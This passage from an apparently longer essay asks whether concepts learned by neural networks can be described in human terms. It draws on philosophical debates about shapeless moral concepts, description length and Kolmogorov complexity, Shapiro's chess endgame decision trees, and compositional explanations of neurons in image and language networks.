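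A definition can be a disjunction of features. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, illustrates this with four games. The first two share feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3. No feature is common to all four, but each game has F1, F2 or F3. Tsu contrasts this with the trivial disjunction "the first game or the second or the third or the fourth". Only the description by features could classify a fifth game.

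Tsu, who defends shapelessness, collects several replies:

- Jay Garfield argues that a pattern people can learn should be short and clear, in which case it is odd that nobody has managed to write it down.
- Jonathan Dancy appeals to Eleanor Rosch's experiments, in which people identified robins as birds faster than penguins. This suggests that we learn what typical members are like, rather than what all members share.
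- John Horty's work on reasoning suggests that we learn defaults, such as "birds fly", along with the conditions that defeat them.

Garfield's reply is less convincing now that trained networks classify photographs using millions of weights that nobody can turn into a short definition. They show that a learner can pick up a pattern that is neither short nor clear. The other two replies are good objections to the claim that the cases share a single feature, but they don't show that the cases lack a pattern. "Close enough to a typical bird" is a descriptive rule once we say how to measure closeness, and a default with its defeating conditions is a rule plus a list of exceptions. Tsu argues that Jackson, Pettit and Smith can't accept defaults without conceding shapelessness. That may be so if shape means a feature that every case shares, but both kinds of rule would still shorten the auditor's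 list.

Tsu's best example shows that a shapeless word can have a short definition. We use "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry. If the two have nothing relevant in common, "jade" is shapeless, but we can still define it in three words as "jadeite or nephrite".

### A pattern that only insiders see

The particularist can also accept that learners pick up a pattern and say that the pattern is cruelty itself, which no one can see without the concept. *Patterns, Particularism and Seeing the Similarity* (2002) uses Wittgenstein's remarks about rules to defend a view of this sort, in which people's practice of seeing things as similar creates the pattern and nothing more basic explains it.

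Roberts makes the disagreement more precise by asking whether the outsider's success is very unlikely or impossible. It is very unlikely if the relevant descriptive features exist but are hard to spot, and impossible if the word is shapeless, because then there is no such pattern to find. Roberts thinks there is no conclusive argument for either view. She also describes a halfway position that is useful in an audit. On this view, "tactful" might mean that an act is good because of certain features, which the definition doesn't list but which all have to do with concern for other people's feelings. An auditor who reported that a goal had something to do with the brightness of surfaces would have given a definition of this kind.

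Väyrynen writes in *Shapelessness in Context* that the strongest conclusion anyone has explicitly defended is Kirchin's, that moral words are shapeless for all we know. Väyrynen replies that they may equally have a shape for all we know, and adds that a word isn't shapeless just because its descriptive pattern is too complex to put into language. Together with the jade example, this means that description length can't settle whether a word is shapeless, because shapeless words can have short definitions and words with a shape can have very long ones.

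Väyrynen mainly argues that the phenomenon has little to do with morality. Kirchin's examples suggest that no description without moral words covers everything we call "kind". But "painful" also seems impossible to capture fully without the idea of pain, and philosophers have had notorious trouble defining even "horse" and "red" in independent terms. So if an auditor finds a concept inside a network and can't define it in existing words, that alone is weak evidence that the concept is alien, because familiar concepts like "horse" are also hard to define.

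### An outsider made of arithmetic

Dancy has suggested that neural networks show how a learner could master a shapeless concept. Marcello Guarini raises doubts about this in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, partly by building simple networks that classify moral cases. He relies on the idea of a surveyable standard, one of limited length and complexity. An auditor also wants such a standard, but a network can succeed at classifying cases without supplying one.

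Suppose, with invented figures, that people describe 10,000 acts without using moral words and label each act kind or not kind. A network trained on these descriptions and labels then correctly predicts the same people's labels for 9,500 of 10,000 new acts, half of which they call kind. Guessing would get about 5,000 right, give or take about 50. Recording the new labels without the network takes 10,000 bits, one per act. With the network, we need to record only which 500 it gets wrong, which takes about 2,860 bits. So the labels have a pattern, and the network's weights express it in arithmetic, apart from the errors. If a network can do this, it is possible to predict which acts these people call kind from descriptions without moral words, at least for acts like those in the test.

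Anyone who has the descriptions of the acts and can repeat the training run exactly needs only the 10,000 training labels, or 10,000 bits, to rebuild the network. The network saves about 0.71 bits per new act, so it takes about 14,000 new acts to save as many bits as the labels use. Similarly, if a child learns a rule from 1,000 yes-or-no examples of kindness, someone who already has a complete account of the child and the examples needs at most 1,000 bits to specify that rule.

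A complete account of a child is a lot to assume, and the particularist has a point here. McDowell, following Stanley Cavell, says that we can go on applying words in the same way because we share "routes of interest and feeling", among much else. So the learner already contains most of the information needed to specify the rule. The argument of Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore shows that the rule has a short description given a human learner, but not that it has one for an outsider.

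To find out, we would have to choose the network carefully. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing is hardly an outsider, since that writing contains countless examples of people calling things cruel and explaining why. A network trained from scratch would be closer to one. Even then, the people who wrote the descriptions mentioned the child's teeth and left out the colour of the wrapper, which already reflects what they care about. If the network succeeded, we would still need further experiments to test whether it applies the same rule to acts unlike any in its training data.

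### Human values from the outside

McDowell imagined a person trying to find the rule behind a community's moral words. Yudkowsky, in his thesis that human values are complex, imagines a machine in that position, with humanity as the community. He claims that the outcomes people value have high Kolmogorov complexity.

The 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a device that can bring about any outcome the user can specify. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user asks for her to be far away from it. The building explodes and throws her body clear. The user could add that she must be alive, and then that she must be uninjured, but each addition leaves other terrible outcomes open. The case is much like Kirchin's chocolate example, except that the device has no information about what the user cares about, so it can't fill in what the user leaves out.

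Yudkowsky doesn't need McDowell's stronger claim that there may be no descriptive pattern at all. If values depend on what goes on in human brains, which are finite, then a complete description exists, as Jackson would expect, but it is very long. Some utilitarians would disagree that the description of morality is long. If right acts are those that produce the most happiness, then "right" has a one-line definition, plus whatever it takes to define happiness, though people's actual wishes could still be complicated.

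The thesis also leaves room for a model to learn human values from human writing, which supplies the missing information.

### Why translation costs more in one direction

The length of a description can depend on the direction of translation, as it did with "furniture" and "carbon". Supervenience also runs in only one direction, since every moral difference comes with a descriptive difference, but painting a fence with the left hand instead of the right usually makes no moral difference. So Jackson's construction can't be reversed, and a vocabulary of only moral words could not express the robot's goal about ultraviolet, however long the description.

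When both vocabularies can express everything, there is a formula for the difference in length. Let V be a full record of human values and g a machine's goal. We can describe both by describing V first and then g with the help of V, or the other way round. Andrei Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin proved that the two totals are nearly equal:

K(V) + K(g | V) ≈ K(g) + K(V | g)

The error grows only with the logarithm of the lengths involved. Rearranging gives

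K(V | g) − K(g | V) ≈ K(V) − K(g)

so the more complex of the two is harder to describe in terms of the other. Suppose that human values take a million bits. The table ignores the small error and compares three possible goals.

| The machine's goal | Describing the goal, given human values | Describing human values, given the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and unrelated to human values (1,000 bits) | 1,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
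| As complex as human values and unrelated to them (1,000,000 bits) | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| One small part of human values, such as a liking for praise (1,000 bits) | about 20 bits, to say which part | about 999,000 bits |

The middle column matters to the auditor, and the last column matters to developers who want to give the machine human values. Yudkowsky's thesis implies that every entry in the last column is large. It doesn't imply that the auditor's report will be long, because K(g | V) can exceed K(g) by at most a small constant, so a goal that is simple in itself also has a short description in human terms. The machine that wants praise has the shortest report in the table, but its goal still leaves out almost everything else people value.

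## A chess endgame rule written in two ways

Some chess endgames are easier to study than a concept like "kind", for which nobody has a complete rule whose length could be measured. With only four pieces on the board, a computer can work out the correct verdict for every position and check any proposed rule against all of them. *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983) gives two kinds of complete rule for one such endgame, both built from the same concepts. They give identical verdicts and are about equally long, but only one looks like something a person could learn.

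Shapiro, a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh, was working on expert systems, programs that make a specialist's decisions and explain them on request. Shapiro's thesis gives the Hoogovens steel mill as an example of what happens without the explanations. Output at the mill dropped abruptly in 1975, after the company installed a highly automated control system. The operators didn't fully understand what the programs were doing, so they stood back and intervened too late.

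### One step from a queen

White has a king and a pawn on a7, one square from where it can become a queen. Black has a king and a rook. It is White's turn, and the task is to decide whether White can force a win. White wins 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions of this kind. The rest are draws or wins for Black, which the rule doesn't have to tell apart. The won positions correspond to the surfaces that the painting robot would paint.

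White wins unless something gets in the pawn's way. Suppose the white king is on g8, the black king on c7 and the rook on d4. If White promotes the pawn to a queen on a8, Black moves the rook to d8, which gives check and attacks the queen at the same time. The black king protects the rook, so White loses the queen whatever happens next and can no longer win.

None of the five endgame books that Shapiro consulted covers this case. With two graduate students, Rob Gordon and Marcel Schoppers, he worked out which features of a position matter. None of the three was a strong player. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, then supplied positions intended to make their rule fail, and they revised it. They ended up with 36 questions, such as "Can White capture the rook safely?" and "Is the white king in check?" One has three possible answers, and the rest are yes-or-no. For each question, a short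 program, averaging about fifteen statements, computes the answer for any position.

The answers to the questions could combine in about 100 billion ways, but only 3,196 combinations occur on the board, and the positions that share a combination are either all won or all not won. So this vocabulary can express the set of won positions exactly.

### Growing a tree from examples

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a verdict. Shapiro's introductory example is about whether to use an umbrella. The first question is whether the weather is dry, blustery or wet. If it is dry or blustery, the verdict is not to use the umbrella. If it is wet, the next question is whether you are sheltered, and if you aren't, the last is whether you are already soaked. You use the umbrella only if you are neither. The tree has three questions and five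 verdicts, which makes eight nodes.

J. R. Quinlan's program ID3, from 1979, builds such trees automatically:

1. Take a small random sample of cases with known verdicts.
2. Choose the question whose answers best separate the verdicts, and split the sample by those answers.
3. Do the same within each group until every group has a single verdict.
4. Try the tree on all the other cases. If it gets any wrong, add some of them to the sample and start again from step 2.

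Sometimes two cases have the same answers to every question but different verdicts. ID3 marks this as a clash, and no tree built from those questions can separate the two cases. Someone has to correct a verdict, redefine a question or add a new one.

Shapiro gave ID3 all the questions at once and ran it 50 times with different settings. The runs produced 50 different trees, each correct for all 209,718 positions. These flat trees have 95.6 nodes on average, and the smallest has 82.

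For the other kind of rule, people divided up the problem before running ID3. They reasoned that White fails to win only if something delays the pawn and Black can exploit the delay. So they named the main kinds of delay and broke some down further. ID3 then built a small tree for each named concept, starting with the most specific. Once a tree was finished, its name could serve as a single question in the tree above it.

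The top tree can be stated in a few sentences. White wins if White can capture the rook safely. Otherwise, White fails to win if there is a simple delay to promotion, if a black piece controls the promotion square, if White is in stalemate, or if Black threatens a delayed skewer (an attack on the king and the queen behind it, after a preparatory check). In all other cases White wins. A separate tree defines what counts as a simple delay.

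### Counting the nodes

Brian Gaines reanalysed the experiment twelve years later. Gaines (1995), in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, puts the structured rule at 122 nodes without explaining the count. The thesis has 108, which is also the sum of its nine trees when questions and verdicts both count as nodes:

| What the small tree decides | Questions | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Does White win? | 5 | 11 |
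| Is there a simple delay to promotion? | 5 | 11 |
| Is there a delayed skewer threat? | 6 | 13 |
| Does a threat of checkmate cause a delay? | 5 | 11 |
| Does the white king's position on a8 cause a delay? | 4 | 9 |
| Does a check cause a delay? | 7 | 15 |
| Does a double attack cause a delay? | 6 | 14 |
| Would the double attack work? | 6 | 13 |
| Can Black soon attack the promotion square? | 5 | 11 |
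| Total | 49 | 108 |

The sizes given for the flat trees also include both kinds of node, so the readable rule's 108 is comparable with their average of 95.6. The readable rule is 13 per cent longer than the average flat tree and 32 per cent longer than the smallest.

A simple code turns these counts into bits. It uses one bit per node to mark it as a question or a verdict, and one more bit per verdict to identify which verdict it is. Naming one of 36 questions takes about 5.2 bits. In the structured rule, a name takes about 5.5 bits because there are eight more names to choose from.

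| | Questions | Nodes | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest flat tree | 40 | 82 | about 331 bits |
| Average flat tree | about 47 | 95.6 | about 386 bits |
| Structured rule | 49 | 108 | about 435 bits |

The programs that answer the questions would add several hundred statements to every row. Even so, all three rules are far shorter than a bare list of verdicts, which takes 209,718 bits.

The structured rule is longer partly because it uses each of its eight intermediate concepts only once, so defining a concept adds more bits than it saves. Unlike "ultraviolet" in the farm example, "simple delay to promotion" doesn't shorten the description. It helps the reader, but the bit count doesn't measure that.

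### Correct for the wrong reasons

One route through the smallest flat tree has fifteen questions and ends in "won". The third establishes that the white king is not in check. The seventh is about which king controls a certain square, and the twelfth is about how the two kings face each other. The thirteenth is about a skewer threat that the designers had defined for positions where the white king *is* in check. Apparently the answer still helps separate the remaining cases, so ID3 uses it. There is probably no chess reason for the question to come up at that point.

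The structured rule, by contrast, includes a redundant test. The tree for checks tests whether White can capture the rook safely, although the top tree has already tested this, and the repeated test never decides a position. But it makes the smaller tree easier to understand, because anyone thinking about a check from a rook would want to know whether the rook is safe.

ID3 also dropped a question the experts had supplied, whether White is already checkmated, because other questions identify the same positions. One checkmated position was classified as not won because the white king was on a8. The classification was right, but Shapiro was dissatisfied, since a program that explains its decisions should give the correct reasons. He suggested letting experts require certain questions, which would make some rules longer.

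There is little firm evidence of how much harder the flat trees are to read. Shapiro rated flat trees built from the database "poor" for human use and the structured rule "excellent", but described no experiment in which chess players tried to apply either. Donald Michie, who held the research grant behind the project, recalled showing chess experts a correct and efficient ID3 tree for an endgame. In his account, which Gaines takes from Quinlan, they found it "just a total blackout" and could make no sense of any part of it. The passage doesn't identify the endgame, so this may have been a different tree.

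The structured rule's development gives better evidence that it was usable. The team developed it from examples alone, before they had a database of correct verdicts. The first version, after four weeks, got 1,918 positions wrong. Six more weeks with Kopec's examples reduced this to 15. When the database arrived, the team found and fixed those 15 errors in under two hours, because the program could print its reasoning step by step and show which answer was at fault. Errors of similar subtlety had previously taken about twenty times as long. The comparison also exposed a mistake in the database, which had recorded a stalemate as a win for White.

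An auditor's plain-language report can be wrong even when the rule behind it is correct, so it needs testing against the system's behaviour. An appendix to the thesis restates the structured rule in English as a teaching manual, with two errors. The manual leaves out the stalemate question, which decides 48 positions. It also requires five conditions to hold before Black counts as able to attack the promotion square soon, whereas the tree requires only the first condition and at least one of the other four. Taken literally, the manual requires the black king to be on both the a-file and the eighth rank, which means on a8. At this point in the tree, 27,677 positions meet the test, and the manual would reject nearly all of them.

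### What the structure was worth

With the structure, ID3 could produce a completely correct rule from 61 examples, whereas the smallest correct tree without it needed 175. Shapiro therefore valued the structure at about 114 examples.

He also built 66 flat trees from only the 61 examples. On average, they classified 72.1 per cent of positions correctly. That is poor, because answering "won" every time would be correct for 61.9 per cent.

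To express this in bits, imagine drawing positions at random and recording the verdict on each. Since 61.9 per cent are wins, an efficient code needs 0.959 bits per verdict. A perfect rule makes the record unnecessary and so saves all 0.959 bits. The 66 flat trees saved 0.151 bits on average, and the best of them saved 0.410. Shapiro credited the structure with the difference between the perfect rule and the average flat tree:

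0.959 − 0.151 = 0.808 bits, or 84 per cent of 0.959

The 84 per cent is a rough figure. As Shapiro acknowledged, part of it may reflect a weakness of ID3, which had to choose among all the questions at once in the flat case but among at most seven in each small tree. The examples also contained more information in the structured case, because the expert labelled each one with the answer to a specific question, such as whether a check causes a useful delay, not just "won" or "not won". The share also depends on the unit of measurement. Measured by accuracy, the flat trees covered 10 of the 38 percentage points between always answering "won" and a perfect score, so the structure would account for about 73 per cent.

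The structure contributed a lot of the information needed to learn the rule, whatever the exact share, but it did not make the rule shorter. Measuring ease of learning instead of length, as Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose, would show the difference, at least with ID3 as the learner.

### The human window

A person could in principle judge these endgames from a table of all 209,718 verdicts, but nobody could memorise it. Searching every sequence of moves needs almost no memory, but a naive search could involve more than 8^38 positions, or about 10^34. Some rules fall between these extremes, and people can understand them and apply them in their heads. Michie called this range the human window, a term from the subtitle of *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning. II* (1982). Elsewhere Michie argued that a program outside the window might be valuable software but wouldn't be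 an expert system, because it couldn't give explanations an expert could relate to.

Shapiro proposed two conditions for a decision tree to fall within the window of rules that people can understand and apply mentally. The tree should be linear, meaning that at most one answer to each question leads to another question while the rest end in verdicts, and it should have no more than about seven questions. All nine small trees meet both conditions. Michie designed a programming language, CDL-1, to accept only rules within this window.

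The experiment gives little support for a limit of seven questions. The team had adopted that limit as a rule of thumb before building the trees, so they never found out whether people could cope with nine or twelve.

An earlier experiment in the same thesis, on king and pawn against king, shows that short, linear trees aren't sufficient for understanding either. Shapiro found its small trees harder to understand than those for the rook endgame, and he blamed the questions. The team had a database of correct verdicts for this endgame, and when a question failed on some position, they tended to patch its definition until the failure went away. This made the questions cumbersome and opaque, so a tree could look simple even though the definitions of its questions were complicated. Two of the trees also had more than seven questions, which may have contributed to the difficulty.

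Sometimes tolerating a few errors is the better remedy. In the same endgame, removing two questions about special cases reduced one tree from 17 nodes to 13. The smaller tree still gave the right answer for 99.998 per cent of positions and was wrong on about two. A two-part code would list those two as exceptions.

### A better notation

Gaines agreed that the flat trees were unreadable but blamed the notation. He found even the nine small trees "fairly difficult to understand". A decision tree often has to repeat questions in several branches. The smallest flat tree, for example, uses nine of its questions twice.

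His alternative was an exception directed acyclic graph (EDAG), a graph of rules with exceptions. It starts with a default verdict. Conditions along each path can override the default, and further conditions can override those exceptions. An example from another endgame starts with "safe", which is right for 613 of 647 cases, and then gives the circumstances in which the other 34 are lost. This is close to how people talk ("it's safe unless..."), and it is also a two-part code in which the list of exceptions can itself have rules.

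Gaines gave a program called Induct the 3,196 combinations of answers, but not the nine concepts. It produced a correct graph that fitted on a page. The upper part of this graph largely matched the graph he got by converting the experts' nine trees. For example, both contain the group of conditions that defines a delayed skewer. The rarer exceptions matched only loosely, and Gaines wanted chess experts to examine those in detail. He didn't test whether anyone could use the graph, so the claim that it is comprehensible rests on his own judgement.

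The graph has a little over 40 conditions, about as many as the smallest flat tree has questions. If the graph is easier to read, that is mostly because of how its conditions are arranged, not its length.

Automatic structuring doesn't always work so well. Gaines mentions an earlier attempt in which Stephen Muggleton's program Duce divided the same problem into 13 sub-problems under human guidance. The solution was correct and structured but had 553 rules.

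Gaines concluded, partly in conflict with Shapiro's 84 per cent, that if a program can recover most of the structure from the answers to the questions, then the experts' knowledge was mainly in the questions. The questions an expert asked were often enough to tell which sub-problem the expert was working on. Gaines cautioned that people had already taken the large step from the squares on which the pieces stand to questions about skewers and opposition. Induct started with the background of a player who knows the standard concepts and has read the books, so its success doesn't show that a program could find a readable rule from raw board positions.

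### When length is a poor guide

The flat and structured rules describe the same set in the same vocabulary, so an alien set can't explain why one is easier to read than the other. The set is a familiar one, the positions that White wins. Given the rules of chess, that phrase defines the set completely, and a procedure that Shapiro sets out in seven steps can compute it by working backwards from positions already decided. The rules and the procedure together may well be shorter than either kind of tree once we include the programs that answer the trees' questions. But like the training program that reproduces a network's weights, this description doesn't help anyone who wants to judge a position without running the procedure.

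An auditor who extracted the smallest flat tree from a trained system, without knowing that the system played chess, might well conclude that its goal was bizarre. The auditor would do better to look for another arrangement of the same rule before calling the goal alien. Choosing the shortest description wouldn't help, because the shortest tree is a flat one.

Length is still informative when it is very large, because no reader could follow a rule that takes a million bits in its best known form, however well someone arranged it. At a few hundred bits, length matters less than how much a reader has to keep in mind at once and whether each part has a meaning on its own. A reader of the structured rule answers at most seven questions in any one tree, while a reader of the flat tree can face fifteen in a row. But the small trees work only because "delay" and "double attack" already meant something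 to the people who chose them. The features inside a trained network have no names, so an auditor has to find out what they respond to before trying to arrange them into a readable rule.

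## Neurons in an image network described by formulas of human concepts

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) automated one way to find what features inside a trained network respond to. Their program searches for the combination of existing words that best matches where a neuron is active.

A neuron, or unit, is a small calculation inside a network. It multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. In the kind of image network that Mu and Andreas studied, each neuron repeats the same calculation across the picture, which gives a map of where it is active. A neuron separates some parts of pictures from others, as the painting robot separated some surfaces from others, so we can ask whether human words describe the division even though a neuron has no goal.

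### Searching for a formula

The network was ResNet-18, trained to recognise types of scene such as corridors and swimming holes. Mu and Andreas examined the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer, just before the network gives its verdict. Their vocabulary came from a collection of photographs in which people had outlined and labelled the contents. The labels cover 1,105 concepts, which are scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours. For each neuron, the program does the following:

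1. Run the photographs through the network and record the neuron's activation at every pixel.
2. Set a threshold that only the highest 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed. The neuron counts as firing at those pixels and nowhere else.
3. Compare the firing pixels with each of the 1,105 concepts and keep the ten concepts that match best.
4. Extend each of the ten with one more concept, using "and", "or" and "not", and keep the ten best results.
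5. Repeat step 4 until the formulas reach a chosen length, then report the best one.

The score for a match is the intersection over union, or overlap for short:

overlap = (pixels where the neuron fires and the formula is true) ÷ (pixels where at least one of these holds)

A perfect match scores 1, and a formula that shares no pixels with the neuron scores 0.

The best single-concept label for unit 106 is "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. The overlap rises to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula joins eight labels with "or" (bullrings, pitches, volleyball, tennis and badminton courts, and three places connected with baseball) and excludes anything labelled "football field" or "railing".

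Mu and Andreas summarise this as sports fields in general, except football fields. The first label alone would have given quite the wrong idea of the neuron.

Single labels also make neurons look more alike than they are. "Pool table" was the best single label for 15 different neurons, and only 42 per cent of the single labels belonged to just one neuron. With three concepts, 97 per cent of the formulas were unique, and with ten, all of them were. Mu and Andreas are probably right to take this as evidence of specialisation, but even two very similar neurons would tend to get different ten-concept formulas, because a few pixels can determine which concept comes tenth.

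### What an overlap of 0.1 is worth

The mean overlap rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and longer formulas added little. Even 0.099 is low. At that overlap, a formula that covers as many pixels as the neuron fires at accounts for only 18 per cent of the firing.

We can express this as a two-part code. In the table, we assume that the neuron fires at 5,000 of a million pixels (about twenty small photographs), that the formula also covers 5,000 pixels, and that we record each pixel separately.

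| Description | Overlap | Bits for the formula | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formula, only a record of where the neuron fires | – | 0 | about 45,400 |
| One concept, average neuron | 0.059 | 10 | about 43,600 |
| Ten concepts, average neuron | 0.099 | 115 | about 41,800 |
| Ten concepts, unit 106 | 0.17 | 115 | about 38,300 |

The average ten-concept formula saves only about 8 per cent of the bits, and the one for unit 106 saves about 16 per cent. These neurons are hard to describe because of the residual, since the formulas take almost no bits.

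Still, the average formula does about forty times better than chance, since a random set of 5,000 pixels would have an overlap of about 0.0025 with the neuron.

Part of the residual also comes from the way Mu and Andreas measured it. The threshold makes every neuron fire at 0.5 per cent of pixels. If beds cover 2 per cent of pixels, the threshold would discard three quarters of the bed pixels even for a neuron that detects beds perfectly, so its overlap with "bed" couldn't exceed 0.25. Rare concepts have the opposite problem. If bullrings cover 0.05 per cent of pixels, "bullring" can't score more than 0.1, and adding "tennis court" can raise the score simply by covering more pixels. The activation maps are also coarse. For a standard input, the last layer of ResNet-18 divides the picture into a 7 by 7 grid, and enlarging that grid can't make it follow the outline of a cradle.

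### Cradle, autobus, fire escape

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons and their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 detected something coherent and that the other 40 were polysemantic, meaning they fired for at least some unrelated things.

In 50 of the 88 coherent neurons, the words in the formula were clearly related. For example, they all had to do with bathrooms. Another 10 neurons detected a narrower version of a labelled concept, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". In the remaining 28, the words looked unrelated even though each neuron detected one kind of thing. An example, shortened to three concepts, is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

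Mu and Andreas saw from the pictures that this neuron detects vertical rails, such as the bars of a cradle, the railings of a fire escape and the uprights between a bus's windows. The vocabulary had no label for vertical rails (the "railing" in the formula for unit 106 evidently didn't cover the bars of a cradle), so the search assembled the concept from labelled things that contain them. This is the clearest real example of a missing word. The robot's owner needed a concept from physics, but the concept missing from this list of 1,105 labels takes only two ordinary English words.

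Together, these 28 neurons and the 40 polysemantic ones make 68 whose formulas might look like arbitrary lists. An auditor who read only the formulas could have called all 68 alien, but for 28 of them (41 per cent) the list had a simple explanation. Some of the other 40 may have one too, since the inspectors counted a neuron as polysemantic whenever they couldn't think of an explanation.

The inspectors could also have erred in the other direction, because people are good at finding something in common among any three pictures. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Their title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They recommend testing an explanation against explicit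 alternatives.

"Vertical rails" can be tested this way, because a neuron that detects vertical rails should also fire for prison bars, which aren't in the formula. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) automate such tests in *CoSy*. They give a neuron's description to an image generator and check whether the generated pictures activate the neuron more than ordinary photographs do. They first tried this on output neurons of ResNet-18, whose correct labels they knew. With the correct label, a generated picture activated the neuron more than an ordinary one 98 per cent of the time. With random labels, it did so 47 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

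Mu and Andreas tested some of their own formulas by editing pictures. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributes to the verdict "swimming hole", and when they coloured the water blue, the verdict changed to "grotto". Several other networks made the same mistake, which suggests that it comes from the photographs they had all learned from. Another neuron contributes to the verdict "clean room" but also fires for ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, ResNet-18 classified it as a clean room. So a list can help an auditor predict mistakes even if nobody knows why its items belong together. (Igloos and clean rooms are both white and rather bare, so there may be a missing word here too.)

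### Explaining the residual

Mu and Andreas suggest three causes for the behaviour their formulas don't capture: noise in the activations, errors by the neurons, and concepts missing from the labels. The search could be a fourth cause, since it keeps only ten candidates at each step and can miss the best formula.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, largely rule out the fourth for short formulas. Their algorithm is guaranteed to find the best formula of a given length among those that add one new concept at a time. The usual search missed this formula for 9 per cent of the neurons in ResNet-18 and 39 per cent of those in another network, DenseNet-161. But for the ResNet-18 neurons on which the two searches disagreed, the best formulas raised the mean overlap only from 0.073 to 0.077.

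They also found formulas that nobody could check against the photographs. For one neuron, the usual search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This implies that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the collection contains no such photograph. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same overlap but excludes only flowers in dining rooms, which do appear in the collection. An auditor could make the same mistake by reporting an exception for circumstances that nobody has observed.

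Another possibility is that the strongest 0.5 per cent of activations are a poor sample of what a neuron does. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) sorted each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and found a three-concept formula for each. The mean overlap was 0.27 for the weakest range and fell steadily to 0.09 for the strongest.

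Of the formulas for the weakest range of activations, 93 per cent were uninformative, often just lists of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey", so weak activations are not as easy to describe as they might seem. Untrained networks got the same kind of formula in every range. Such a formula covers so many pixels that it overlaps with almost anything. Two random halves of a picture, for instance, have an overlap score of about a third. An overlap score therefore means little without the score for an untrained network to compare it with.

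In the stronger ranges, some neurons became more specific. One responded to streets in narrower and narrower contexts as its activation increased. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks, each at a different strength. La Rosa and colleagues judged that only about 15 per cent of neurons fired for related things across all five ranges, though they caution that this is subjective. In the original sample, which covered only the strongest activations, the share was 69 per cent. A description that fits a neuron's strongest activations can therefore be wrong about its weaker ones.

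Some of the residual is almost certainly inexpressible in the vocabulary of 1,105 labels, because a neuron can fire at one point on a painted wall and not at another with exactly the same labels. ID3 would report this as a clash. An auditor could measure this part of the residual by grouping pixels with identical labels and counting how often a neuron fires at some pixels in a group but not others.

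But English has many words that the labels lack, as the example of the vertical rails showed. A narrow vocabulary and a crude measurement could explain what we know of the residual, and nothing we know of it requires a concept that people couldn't state. However, the overlap scores don't show how much each cause contributes.

### A network that reads sentences

Mu and Andreas also applied their method to a language inference network, which decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The vocabulary was the 2,000 most common words, parts of speech and a few measures of how many words the sentences share. For this network, the overlap was still rising when the formulas had passed 30 concepts.

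One likely reason is that the vocabulary describes single words, while the network has to compare whole sentences. The formulas can then express meaning only as a list of words. For example, one neuron fires when the second sentence contains "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping", which often go with a contradiction in the training data, and another responds to "nobody".

The highest overlap among the published examples, 0.586, belongs to a neuron that Mu and Andreas mark as unclear. Its formula is true when the first sentence contains a noun and the second doesn't contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Most pairs of sentences meet these conditions, so we learn little from the formula about what the neuron does.

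In the language network, the higher a neuron's overlap with its formula, the less accurate the network was when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). In the image network, the correlation was weaker and positive (0.31). Mu and Andreas explain that a rule about single words is too simple to capture what a sentence implies, so a neuron that follows such a rule is relying on a shortcut. In the language network, these shortcuts were therefore easier to describe in words than the behavior of the other neurons.

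### From "cat or car" to a V shape

For several years, many researchers thought polysemantic neurons, which respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things, were unavoidable. Anthropic (2023) argued that because so many neurons behave this way, the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons has to represent unrelated concepts with the same neuron. If so, "cat or car" would be a genuine disjunction, and no new word would shorten it. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixtures into cleaner features.

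Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish this view, but in October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mostly a mistake. According to Newsroom America (2026), he now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. If so, "cat or car" would stand in for a word the vocabulary lacks, as "cradle or autobus or fire escape" does.

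The essay reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Afterwards, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He adds that these figures depend on how much weight weak activations get and on what counts as one job. Related idioms in two languages, for example, could count as one job or two.

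Cammarata traces most of the remaining apparent mixtures to how neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". As in Tsu's example of the four games, neighbouring items on the list have something in common but the first and last don't. The list still has a short explanation in terms of the neuron's history. An auditor with only the finished network could easily miss this explanation, so copies saved during training might be worth keeping for this reason alone.

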